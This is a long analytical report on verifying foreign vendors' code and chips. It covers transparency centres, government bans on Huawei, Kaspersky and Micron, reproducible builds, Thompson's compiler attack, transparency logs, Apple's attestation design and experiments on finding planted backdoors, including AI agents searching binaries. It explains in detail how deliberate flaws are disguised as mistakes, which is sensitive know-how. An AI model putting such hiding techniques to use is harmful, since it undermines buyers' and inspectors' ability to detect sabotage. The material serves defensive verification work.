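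A centre could still be useful even if few people visit it. The book chapter *The Cyber Security Transparency Centre in Brussels* argues that Huawei's willingness to show its code suggests that it trusts its own software. This argument has some merit, because any visitor might find a function hidden in readable source code. But the risk is small when visitors are few and stay only briefly, and a vendor could avoid it by leaving the function out of the code it shows them.

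### Microsoft's code in China and Russia

China joined Microsoft's programme in February 2003, soon after it began. But in May 2014 the Chinese government barred Windows 8 from new central government computers. Microsoft then formed a joint venture with a state-owned electronics group and in 2017 presented a version of Windows 10 for Chinese government use. In this version, administrators could remove features such as Microsoft's cloud storage, control updates and use China's own encryption.

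That product is probably the best evidence that cooperating on security helped Microsoft sell to a wary state. Chinese officials got control over parts of the product as well as a chance to read its code. Even so, procurement guidelines from December 2023 directed government agencies towards operating systems and processors on a state-approved list of "safe and reliable" products, all of them Chinese.

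Russia has also restricted state purchases of foreign software. Since 2016, its public bodies have had to buy software from a register of Russian products if the register lists a suitable one. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in important critical infrastructure by January 2025. Microsoft had suspended new sales in Russia earlier that month.

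With these decisions, both governments wanted to build up domestic industries and depend less on American companies. As far as is publicly known, neither was acting on a hidden function that its reviewers had found in Windows. Reading the source code could do little to reduce dependence on American companies, since even a government that has verified every line of Windows still needs Microsoft to supply new versions and fix security holes.

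### Huawei after Brussels and Bonn

In January 2020 European Union governments agreed on measures for securing 5G networks. Under these measures, they were to judge suppliers partly on non-technical grounds, such as ties to a foreign government and the laws of the supplier's home country. A visit to Huawei's transparency centre could not improve the company's position on either of these grounds.

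In October 2020 the Belgian operators Proximus and Orange Belgium chose Nokia to replace Huawei's equipment in their mobile networks. Huawei had built its Brussels transparency centre for customers like these. Belgium's government was preparing restrictions on high-risk suppliers at the time, so the operators may have been responding to political risk rather than to technical doubts of their own.

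German operators kept buying from Huawei for longer. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei had supplied 59 per cent of the radio equipment in the country's 5G networks. The operators already had a lot of Huawei equipment that would have been expensive to replace, which would explain their choice even if the Bonn laboratory had no influence on it.

In July 2024 the German government and the operators agreed to remove components from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from the core of 5G networks by the end of 2026. The operators would also replace the two companies' management systems in the rest of the 5G network by the end of 2029. The agreement left much of the radio hardware in place, which makes sense if the main worry is that a vendor could use the management software to interfere remotely. In November 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would not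 allow Huawei components in its future 6G network.

The European Commission reported in June 2023 that ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, and it judged restrictions on Huawei and ZTE to be justified. In January 2026 it proposed making the removal of such suppliers from mobile networks compulsory, allowing three years for key components. The European governments that restricted or excluded Huawei did so after it had opened its code to customers, and Britain ordered the company's removal in 2020 after a decade of much closer inspection.

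### Why the United States refused Kaspersky's offers

Kaspersky made its first big offer of transparency after it had lost the US government as a customer. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products because of its alleged ties with Russian intelligence. The following month Kaspersky promised an independent review of its source code and three transparency centres, one of them in the United States, as Fortune (2017) reported. Kaspersky fought the ban in court and lost, and the ban became permanent in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

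Kaspersky did open an American centre, in Woburn, Massachusetts, but it had little visible effect on policy. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to examine Kaspersky's sales to private customers as well, and in June 2024 the Commerce Department banned them. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales on 20 July and stop updating existing customers' software on 29 September. The ban exempted some purely informational services, such as training. Kaspersky no longer includes Woburn in its list of 13 centres.

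The US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) is based on what the Russian government could make Kaspersky do, not on any proven misuse of the software. Russian law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it. Antivirus software has unusually deep access to a computer because it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The department argued that Russia could use this access to copy data or install malicious software.

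Kaspersky replied that it had safeguards against this, and that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals. The department answered that its data policies were internal ones that "can be modified by Kaspersky leaders at will". It also pointed to two kinds of harm that would not require any malicious code:

- Kaspersky could withhold updates from selected customers, leaving them open to known attacks.
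- It could tell Russian hackers which computers ran which vulnerable programs, because its scanning already gave it this information.

Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and staffing, and a set of technical measures. The department rejected the operational and staffing changes because the company's foreign employees, including those in Russia, would still have technical access. It found that none of the data-protection measures was "completely effective", alone or together. In particular, they did not adequately address vulnerabilities that might enter the source code during development, which took place mostly outside the United States. The department answered each proposal in an appendix that it kept secret because it contained business information. The public part does not specifically mention source-code review.

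Kaspersky gave its own account a month later in *A shield of trust*, which describes an offer that went much further than a transparency centre. An independent organisation, reporting to a local regulator, could have examined all new code and virus-database updates before customers received them. In the strictest version, the reviewer could block an update, and every approved update would need its digital signature as well as Kaspersky's. The reviewer would have the entire source code with its history, and a copy of the build system so that it could compile the code and compare the binaries. Kaspersky also offered to keep customers' data in a country the buyer trusted and to let a reviewer inspect what the software collected.

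Kaspersky's claim that the department had "simply ignored" this proposal seems too strong, since the department met the company several times, asked for more details and wrote that it had considered all the proposed measures. But the public cannot check how well it considered them. Kaspersky (2024) also complained that the decision relied on "theoretical concerns" instead of a comprehensive evaluation of its products. The department would probably have agreed that its concerns were theoretical, because its case was about what could happen in future.

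Kaspersky's strictest proposal would have met one of the department's concerns quite well. If Russia ordered the company to send malicious code to American customers, an outside reviewer would have a chance to find it and could refuse to sign it. The proposal would not have met the concern about withheld updates, because a reviewer cannot write a missing update, and antivirus software quickly becomes less useful without updates. Local data storage might have made it harder to tell hackers about vulnerable computers, though Kaspersky would still have known about any security holes its researchers found. Probably no foreign vendor could meet the standard of "completely effective".

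Russian pressure on Kaspersky has seemed no less likely since 2017. Ties between the Russian state and three Russian security companies, including Kaspersky, have strengthened since the invasion of Ukraine, according to a think-tank analysis discussed in *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025). In March 2022, more than three years after Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre, in Switzerland, the German cybersecurity agency advised users to replace the company's antivirus software, warning that it might be forced to carry out attacks.

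Kaspersky publishes the number of government requests it receives. It reported 42 in the first half of 2025, all from Russia and Brazil and all for non-personal technical information, and said it rejected as many as 10 per cent of them (Kaspersky, 2025). However, it might not be free to disclose the most worrying kind of request.

Kaspersky's sales bookings grew by 11 per cent in 2023, and government agencies in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand have taken part in its security training. The transparency programme may have helped with some of these relationships, but the company's figures do not link any particular sale to a code review.

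### Tesla passes, Micron fails

The most encouraging case is Tesla in China, where officials worried that data from the cars' cameras might go abroad. From March 2021 they kept Teslas out of military sites, and the restrictions later spread to other government bodies and apparently to some hospitals and research institutes, according to Geopolitechs' *China lifted ban on Tesla vehicles*.

In April 2024 two Tesla models passed four data-security tests, according to CGTN's *Tesla passes data security tests in China, restrictions further lifted* (2024). The Chinese car industry association and the national computer emergency response team announced the result. The tests were voluntary and covered matters such as facial recognition and the collection of data inside the car, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk in China*. Several Chinese carmakers, including BYD and Nio, also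 passed, but Tesla was the only foreign company to do so, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla Is Only Foreign Carmaker to Pass China’s Auto Data Security Requirements*. Tesla had already opened a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 to store its Chinese data locally and had hired outside auditors to check its information security.

Some restrictions seem to have eased afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported in July 2024 that the province of Jiangsu had put Tesla on a government procurement list for the first time. It is less clear how far the change went. Media reports that China had lifted its ban on Teslas in sensitive areas relied on a statement by the company, and the industry association did not mention the ban being lifted. China Daily's *Sources* (2024) reported that Tesla was still negotiating with the authorities to lift all the restrictions.

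The tests were not the only reason for this. Elon Musk met China's premier on the day the results came out, and Tesla built its cars for the Chinese market in Shanghai, so the government had economic reasons to welcome the company. But the tests gave officials a respectable technical reason for relaxing the rules, and Tesla faced the same requirements as its Chinese competitors. The tests were also manageable because, like checks of a declared function, they covered specific behaviour, such as what a car does with pictures of faces.

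By contrast, China's review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, led to a partial ban. The country's cyber regulator opened the review in March 2023, a few months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In May it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them, but it did not publish the technical evidence. Micron said in June that about half of its sales to customers based in China were at risk. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company would stop supplying chips for servers in Chinese data centres after failing to recover from the ban.

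Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator found a real vulnerability. Many saw the decision as retaliation for the export controls, and the timing makes this plausible. China could also do without the vendor's memory chips, because South Korean and Chinese companies made competing ones. A vendor of AI accelerators that agrees to a government review therefore risks a damaging verdict that it cannot rebut, even if its product is secure.

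### What inspectors could learn

Reading source code makes it easier to find mistakes that an attacker could exploit. A government that reviews a foreign product to protect itself may therefore learn how to attack the vendor's other customers. Those customers may also object to the vendor allowing the review.

Reuters reported in 2017 that Western companies had to let laboratories examine the source code of certain security products for backdoors before selling them in Russia. The laboratories' clients included the FSB (Russia's domestic intelligence service) and the agency responsible for technical export control. Cisco, IBM and SAP were among the companies that agreed. The reviews typically took place in "clean rooms" where inspectors could read code but not copy or alter it.

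One review covered ArcSight, a program from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) that monitors a network for signs of attack. The American military also used it. Former intelligence officials and independent experts told Reuters that the review could help Russia find weaknesses in ArcSight. HPE said that it had supervised the inspectors at a site outside Russia, that no code had left the premises, and that the review had not compromised its products. The laboratory said that it had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian authorities, but that it told the vendor first.

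The review gave HPE the certificate it needed to sell ArcSight to the Russian public sector, and it is one of the clearest examples of code inspection opening a government market. By allowing the review, HPE also accepted a risk on behalf of the US government, and the American military had reason to object.

Symantec, the American maker of Norton antivirus software, stopped allowing such reviews in early 2016. It told Reuters that one of the Russian laboratories was not independent enough of the state. Its chief executive, Greg Clark, later said that reviews by any foreign government could endanger users, though he had seen no evidence that one had led to an attack. Symantec lost some business in Russia by refusing. In 2018 the US Congress passed a law requiring the military's technology suppliers to disclose any foreign government reviews of their source code. An American chip company that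 let Chinese inspectors review its firmware could therefore face problems with the US government, even if the review reassured the Chinese government.

Kaspersky tries to reduce the risk by excluding any intelligence or law enforcement agency that has a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations. This is sensible for its customers, but these agencies employ many of the people best at finding hidden functions. GCHQ, which supervised Huawei's inspection in Britain, carries out offensive operations, so Kaspersky would presumably have to turn it away. Keeping reviewers on a supervised site also offers limited protection, because a good inspector can remember a flaw without taking any code home.

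### Shallow reviews and legal compulsion

Governments that reject a vendor's offer of inspection may think that the review is too shallow to find a hidden function, or that the vendor's home government could force the vendor to add one later, whatever the review shows.

A vendor can make a shallow review deeper by admitting more inspectors, letting them stay longer and use their own tools, and giving them everything they need to match the source code to the product. Microsoft improved its reviews in this way when it began allowing compilation, which it had previously forbidden. Huawei allowed a much deeper review in Britain than in Brussels. Most transparency centres can still be criticised for shallow reviews, because a few visits of at most two weeks cannot cover a large product.

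More inspection of the present product cannot stop a government from later compelling the vendor to change it. The buyer in the first section thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a chip already contains a hidden function. If the buyer also sees a 20 per cent chance, again an invented figure, that the vendor's government will later have one added to a clean chip, the total risk is 44 per cent. The clean report in that section's example lowers the chance of an existing function to 13 per cent and the total risk to about 30 per cent. Even a perfect inspection that found nothing would leave the total at 20 per cent.

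The objection that governments can compel vendors also has limits. Every vendor is subject to some government's laws, so a state that applied the objection consistently could buy only from its own companies or from countries it trusted. Larger states have been moving in that direction for software and telecoms equipment, but few could do it for advanced AI accelerators. The objection also matters less when the vendor has little control after the sale. Antivirus software needs constant updates and sends information back to its maker, but an accelerator could run much longer without new firmware if its owner accepted known flaws.

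When a product needs updates, an outside reviewer in another country with the power to block them could offer some protection against government compulsion. The vendor's government could still order a malicious update, but the vendor would have to get it past the reviewer's inspection. Kaspersky proposed this arrangement for its American customers, but it was never tested. For a chip, the buyer would need hardware that rejected firmware without the reviewer's signature, and would have to trust that the circuits enforced this. A reviewer also couldn't prevent the vendor's government from ordering the vendor to stop supplying updates, spare parts or new chips.

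## How can inspectors know that the code they read is the code the chip runs?

A reviewer with the power to block firmware updates, as Kaspersky proposed, has to know that the file awaiting approval was built from the source code the reviewer has read. The buyer then has to know that the chip is running only that file. Someone could substitute different code at any of the several steps between source code and a running chip.

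| Step | What should happen | How different code could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The vendor shows inspectors the code it uses for the product | The vendor builds the product from another copy |
| Build | A compiler turns the source into a binary, and other tools add libraries and settings | A doctored compiler inserts extra code, or the build pulls in a library nobody inspected |
| Signature | The vendor signs the binary with its signing key | The vendor signs a different binary, or a thief with the key signs one |
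| Delivery | Every customer receives the same file | One customer receives a special version, also correctly signed |
| Installation | The chip checks the signature and loads the file | An older signed version stays in place |
| Operation | The chip runs only the firmware it loaded | The firmware fetches more code later, or the circuits do something that no firmware asked for |

Since the vendor's signature cannot reassure a buyer who distrusts the vendor, the first useful check is to repeat the build.

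### Why honest builds of the same code differ

Inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary on sale. With ordinary tools the two files will probably differ even if everyone is honest, for dull reasons:

- Build tools often write the current date and time into the file.
- The compiler may record the folder where it found the source code, and that folder has a different name on every machine.
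- Computers do not always list files in the same order, and some tools join the pieces of a program in whatever order they receive them.
- Two versions of a compiler can translate the same line into different instructions.

Engineers can remove each of these differences. They can use the date of the last source change instead of the current time, shorten folder names to the part everyone shares, sort the files alphabetically, and give everyone a package with the exact versions of the compiler and other tools. The build is then reproducible, and its result should stay the same over time and across machines, according to *Lila* (2026), a paper about monitoring such builds.

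People normally compare two builds using cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that shares it. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added to the sentence, it begins with ef537f25.

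Suppose a vendor compiles its firmware on 3 March in a folder called "anna", and an inspector compiles the same source on 14 April in a folder called "ben". They might get the following results (the hashes are invented and shortened to eight characters).

| Build | Vendor's hash | Inspector's hash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | 91c4e07a | 3fd2586b |
| Same date | 6a0b73de | c85519f4 |
| Same date and folder name | 27e8b1c9 | 27e8b1c9 |

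The vendor signs the file and ships it. The customer removes the signature, which nobody could have reproduced without the key, and hashes the rest. If the result is 27e8b1c9, the customer has the same program the inspector built. Adding even one instruction would have changed the hash.

The first row doesn't show how much the two files differ, so the inspector would have to compare them byte by byte. HCSEC, struggling with Huawei's build process, was willing to accept small differences that were easy to explain. An exact match is safer, because even a seemingly harmless difference in the build number could matter if the firmware reads that number and behaves differently when it has a particular value.

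A match like this removes one weak point in an inspection. If the buyer in the earlier example is certain that the code matches, and the other figures stay the same, a clean report lowers suspicion to about 10 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when the chance of a match was 50 per cent.

Reproducible builds are well established in open-source software. Developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, launched the Reproducible Builds Project in 2015, and *Reproducible Builds* (2021) draws on their effort to make all of Debian reproducible. Google's Chromium browser is also reproducible. But *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing until someone independent repeats the builds, and that very few people do.

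If a chip vendor keeps its source code secret, the inspectors would have to compile it themselves, because nobody else outside the company could. They could still publish the hash of the compiled firmware, which reveals nothing useful about the source. If laboratories in several countries built the same firmware and published the same hash, a buyer would need to trust only one of them to believe that the firmware matches the source.

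### Thompson's compiler

All these laboratories would presumably use the compiler the vendor recommended. If that compiler secretly added a function to the firmware, every laboratory would produce the same corrupted binary, and all the hashes would match.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how someone could do this without leaving a trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the paper as a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. His target was the Unix program that checks passwords at login.

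Thompson first altered the compiler's source code so that when the compiler processed the login program, it added an instruction to accept either the user's own password or one Thompson knew. This would not have stayed secret for long, because anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen the change.

So Thompson made a second alteration, which took effect when the compiler compiled its own source code and put both alterations into the new version. Programmers had written the compiler in C, the language it translates, and used each version to compile the next. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and removed both alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source code produced another corrupted compiler, which turned the login program's clean source code into a program that let him in.

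A binary can contain something that its source code does not, and Thompson gave a harmless example. In C, "\v" stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. Someone has to put the number 11 into the compiler's source once. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the existing binary already contains the number and passes it on to every later version.

Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force study of the security of Multics, an older operating system. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", however carefully people read the source. He said he could equally have chosen another tool that processes programs, or a processor's microcode, where a well-installed bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

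A chip vendor that wanted to hide something would usually have easier options than corrupting the compiler, such as showing inspectors one program and shipping another. Corrupting the compiler becomes attractive once inspectors can repeat the build. It might also suit an intelligence agency that wanted to get into a vendor's products without the vendor knowing.

### Compiling the compiler twice

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler analysed a way to use a second compiler from a different source to catch Thompson's attack. Someone else had sketched the idea in a few sentences online, but Wheeler worked out the assumptions, proved that the method works if they hold, and tried it on real compilers.

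Take the simple case of a compiler that programmers build with an earlier copy of itself. Call the suspect binary A and its source code s. Let T be another compiler that the inspectors trust. The test has three steps:

1. Use T to compile s. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile s again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will not be identical to A, because T generates instructions differently. But if T works properly, B does what s specifies, which is also what an untampered A should do. Two compilers that do the same thing should turn the same source into the same binary, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden code, the comparison will show a difference, because that code was in neither T nor s and so will not be in C. If programmers built A with some other compiler, the inspectors use that compiler's source in step 1 instead.

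The proof assumes that T translates the source used in step 1 correctly and that the inspectors can trust their computer and the program that compares the files. T can contain malicious code as long as none of it affects this test. An honest compiler will pass only if it gives the same output every time, whichever machine it runs on.

If C and A match, and the assumptions hold, A does what its source code specifies. A match would not reveal anything harmful written openly in the source, so inspectors still have to read it. If the files differ, inspectors have to find out why, and the reason may be innocent. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use, and one that somebody had deliberately corrupted. He recalled that many attempts with GCC failed even though he and a colleague had expected them to work.

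There may be only one compiler that can produce code for an accelerator's unusual controllers. A firmware compiler normally runs on an ordinary computer, so inspectors need an independent way to build that compiler rather than a second compiler for the chip. But they would need the compiler's source code as well as the firmware's, and the vendor may have bought the compiler from someone else.

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends bootstrappable builds as another defence. Engineers start with a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a simple compiler, and work up to the full one. The paper recommends combining this with reproducible builds and regular source code audits.

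### The next version

Inspectors have to repeat all of this for every new firmware version the vendor signs. Vendors and system designers have several ways to limit what a new version can do to a buyer, and these methods protect against different threats.

| Measure | Threat it meets | Threat that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of releases | A secret version for one customer | A harmful version for everyone |
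| Attestation | Firmware that someone has replaced or failed to update | A chip that reports falsely |
| Rollback rule | An old version with known security holes | A harmful new version |
| Buyer-controlled updates | New firmware that the buyer has not approved | Security holes that stay open while the buyer waits |

A public log, often called a transparency log, lists the hash of every release. The vendor can add entries but cannot remove or change them unnoticed. In the simplest design, the log hashes each new entry together with the previous result. Anyone who saved last month's result can recompute the chain to check that no older entry has changed. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a release is among a million entries.

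The log only helps if something rejects firmware that is missing from it. With that check in place, the vendor cannot send a doctored version to a single foreign customer without putting its hash where everyone can see it. The log's operator could still show different logs to different people, so customers need to compare what they see. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a paper on checking software packages, cites a research design called CHAINIAC, in which independent servers also repeat the build and jointly sign a release before anyone installs it.

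Attestation lets a customer check whether the code on the chip is the code they approved. Each request contains a new random number that the chip must include in its signed statement, so nobody can replay an old statement. With a reproducible build, the customer can check the statement against the inspectors' own hashes instead of the vendor's reference values.

Rollback protection can leave a buyer with no approved firmware to run if the chip raises its stored version number with every update. Suppose inspectors have approved version 7, and the buyer installs version 8 before they approve it. If the inspectors later reject version 8, the buyer can't return to version 7, because the chip blocks any version below the stored number. The buyer could return to it if the chip raised the number only after the inspectors had approved the new version.

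With buyer-controlled updates, the buyer itself holds the second signature from Kaspersky's proposal, so a government order to the vendor would not be enough to get malicious code onto the chip. But reviewing updates delays security fixes. If inspectors need two months to review each release, known security holes stay open for two months. An emergency procedure could shorten the wait, but a malicious update might well be labelled as an emergency.

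### Apple's cloud servers

Apple combines several of these measures in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it introduced in 2024. PCC handles requests that need a larger AI model than the user's iPhone or other Apple device can run. The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple wanted to give users some evidence that the servers would not keep or leak their data.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the hashes of all PCC software in an append-only public log. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it. Apple also promises to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if an update comes out first.

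Outsiders can then download the binaries, check that the log is consistent, and run a PCC release on a Mac, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. Apple publishes the source code of only some components, so researchers mostly have to work from the binaries. This is harder than reading source code, but they don't need to trust the compiler, because anything it added is in the binary.

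The 90-day window is a weakness because a new release could handle users' data for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it. The log would preserve evidence of what had run, which should discourage misconduct, but a buyer worried about a sudden shutdown or a single theft of data would want the code inspected before it runs.

Researchers have used this access to find problems. In July 2026 a researcher described a flaw in the code that sets up a PCC server, which could let an attacker write files with full privileges and break PCC's privacy guarantees. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Publishing the software clearly helped here, but the flaw also shows that servers can run exactly the code in the log and still be insecure.

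PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, as Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported. These servers use Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and, as Nvidia confirmed, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. By November, Apple's most capable cloud model was running on Nvidia processors there, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). So the approach now works commercially on the kind of accelerator that foreign buyers worry about.

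Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it will publish all the binaries for the Google servers too, and that Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved. It keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. It said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

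PCC is a better model for a large customer than for a small one. Apple could get Google and Nvidia to adapt their systems to its requirements, and it wrote or approved the software on the servers. A foreign ministry that buys a few thousand accelerators may want the same terms but has much less bargaining power.

### Who signs the attestation

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that computes the hashes and signs them with its private key. If the manufacturer has designed the chip to report the approved hashes while running other code, the signature will still be valid and the customer's software will accept the attestation.

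*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, praised parts of Apple's original PCC design but said attestation gave users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also makes the phone that checks the attestation. PCC therefore protects well against a hacker or a rogue employee at a data centre, and makes careless changes easier to spot. It offers less protection to someone who thinks Apple itself would deliberately rig its hardware.

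Apple has partly solved this problem on the Google servers. It requires the software on any component that could leak users' data if compromised to be attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. According to InfoQ (2026), this means that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain. This is an improvement, and a buyer of accelerators could ask for something similar. However, all three companies are American. A buyer who fears that the US government could pressure one of them will probably think it could pressure two, and would want the second root of trust to come from another country.

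Outsiders with physical access to a server can also attack attestation. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that such attackers could extract attestation keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use these keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections.

The attack matters most to people who rely on attestations from machines that someone else controls. A company that keeps its accelerators in its own guarded building has little reason to fear it. A customer renting accelerators abroad has more reason, because the data-centre operator could carry it out. So does a government that wants accurate reports from a governed chip about the chip's owner, since the owner has the chip, plenty of time and a motive to falsify the reports.

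## How likely are reviewers to find a function that was hidden on purpose?

Inspectors who know they have read the right program still have to notice the hidden function. The first section's calculation used two invented figures for the chance of noticing, 90 per cent and 20 per cent, and the value of a clean report depended heavily on which was right. There seems to be no published measurement for accelerator firmware, but experiments on other software have produced detection rates between about 20 and 80 per cent.

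### A weakness that looks like a mistake

A vendor that wants a secret way into its product can deliberately leave out a check on incoming data and remember where the gap is. Careless programmers leave out such checks every day, so the gap is less obvious than a command written for secret access.

The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write short, readable C code that looks innocent to other programmers but misbehaves when triggered. An entry earns extra points if the flaw could pass for an honest mistake. The 2015 contest received more than 40 entries (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*).

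In the 2015 challenge, two imaginary countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors record each warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, a list of radiation counts at different energies. The spectrum is secret, so a program compares it with a reference and shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison that normally worked but would accept a fake warhead under conditions the host country could arrange.

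The winning program has 66 lines, and Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, invites readers to look for the flaw before he reveals it. The program uses the name "float_t" for a type of number. In one file the name means a number stored in eight bytes, but in another it means a number stored in four. When the first file passes the list of counts to the second, the second reads every count as two numbers. This has two effects:

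- The comparison stops halfway through the list and ignores the rest of the spectrum.
- In the half it does read, large and small counts come out close together, so a little plutonium looks much like a full load.

A cheating country could therefore leave a small amount of plutonium in the fake and add another material whose radiation appears in the second half of the spectrum. The added material would get the fake past an earlier check on total energy, and the later comparison would exclude it.

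Each file looks correct on its own, and the rest of the program compares spectra in a standard way. Anyone who noticed the mismatch would probably assume the programmer forgot that C's mathematics library already uses the name. One runner-up typed "sinf" instead of "isinf", so the program calculated a sine instead of checking for an infinite value. Some other entries misbehaved only if somebody tampered with the computer's clock or changed the owner of a log file.

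Some of the disguises were weak. About a third of the entrants relied on the same trick with undefined numbers, and Craver thought many of these programs would look suspicious because they divided without checking for zero. The contest did not measure how many reviewers each entry would fool, but it does show that a deliberate flaw can be easy to deny, even in a program only a page or two long.

A missing length check could serve as a remote off-switch for an accelerator if it made the chip hang on receiving a particular malformed message. If inspectors found the flaw, the vendor could apologise and fix it like any other bug.

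A long list of bugs is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose one vendor ships firmware with 300 accidental security bugs, and another with 299 accidental bugs and one that it planted. The two inspection reports would look almost the same. HCSEC had this problem with Huawei's badly written code. A short list doesn't prove innocence either, since a skilled team could write excellent firmware and plant a single flaw in it.

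Some discoveries are harder to pass off as mistakes, such as a command that works only with a secret key held by the vendor. A vendor that expects an audit might prefer a bug that looks accidental, but anyone else who finds that bug can use it too. Buyers can benefit from finding a bug even if they don't know why it is there, because fixing it prevents its use.

### What human reviewers find

Most experiments on code review use flaws that resemble honest mistakes. In one from 2013, 30 hired developers looked for seven known security flaws in a small web application, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily better at it. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist.

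Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change was less than 150 lines long and contained one of two security flaws, both caused by a failure to check what a user had entered:

- The first let an attacker insert database commands into an employee number, an attack that appears in many textbooks. Of the 80 people who reviewed this version, 52 found the flaw.
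- The second let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and so receive money instead of paying it. Only 14 of the 66 people who reviewed this version found the flaw.

The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a security flaw and let them look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still did not.

The second flaw is probably the better guide to hidden functions, because a vendor would avoid textbook flaws. But the participants were volunteers recruited online who did not know at first that the experiment was about security. Specialists in a government laboratory should do better, although they would have to search far more than 150 lines.

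Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, had his students plant malicious functions in a simple voting program and then audit one another's work. In *Hack-a-vote* (2008), he doubted that official testing of real voting machines would catch malicious code like his students', because real voting software is much larger and more complex.

The most encouraging experiment combined human reviewers with an automatic checker. In *Collaborative verification of information flow for a high-assurance app store*, programmers add notes to an app's source code about how it handles sensitive information, and the tool checks the code against the notes. Five corporate teams received the tool's source code and design documents and tried to write malicious apps that it would miss. Reviewers analysed 72 apps with 576,000 lines of code in total, and 57 of the apps contained a malicious function. The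 tool caught 82 per cent of these functions, and 96 per cent of the ones that involved the flow of information.

This experiment is particularly relevant because the attackers knew how the checker worked and designed against it, as a dishonest vendor would. The method seems better suited to detecting covert copying or location reporting than to detecting a shutdown function, which need not send any information out. It also requires source code and a vendor willing to add about six notes per 100 lines.

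Human reviewers had to check the tool's possible false alarms, which took an auditor who did not know the app about 30 minutes per 1,000 lines, or 2,000 lines an hour. At that speed, ten people could cover five million lines in just over six weeks. The visitors to Microsoft's transparency centre in the earlier example, reading unaided at 200 lines an hour, would need ten times as long.

### AI agents searching compiled programs

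Until recently, a buyer without the source code needed scarce specialists to search the compiled program, or binary, because compiling removes most of the names and structure that help people understand a program. A decompiler can turn the binary back into something like source code, but the result is hard to read. An AI agent, a language model that can run such tools by itself, can now do some of this work.

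For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs and gave AI agents only the binaries. The agents could use tools such as Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency. In most tests, an agent had to report that there was a backdoor and give the location of the function containing it.

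The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 per cent of the tasks. One backdoor let an attacker run commands on a web server by putting them in an undocumented part of a request. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, found it within five minutes by listing which parts of the program could run commands and then decompiling the suspicious one.

These backdoors were simple enough that a skilled specialist could have found them fairly easily. In one test, the researchers added seven lines to a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command it received in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the instruction that ran the command, but it did not check where the command came from and dismissed the instruction as part of the program's normal ability to run scripts.

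An agent could easily make the same mistake with a governed chip. A declared licence check gives the chip a legitimate reason to contain code that stops it working. To find a second, hidden way of stopping the chip, an agent would have to trace every route to that code instead of accepting the obvious explanation. Grabowski and colleagues found that agents struggled when backdoors resembled legitimate means of access and when files were large.

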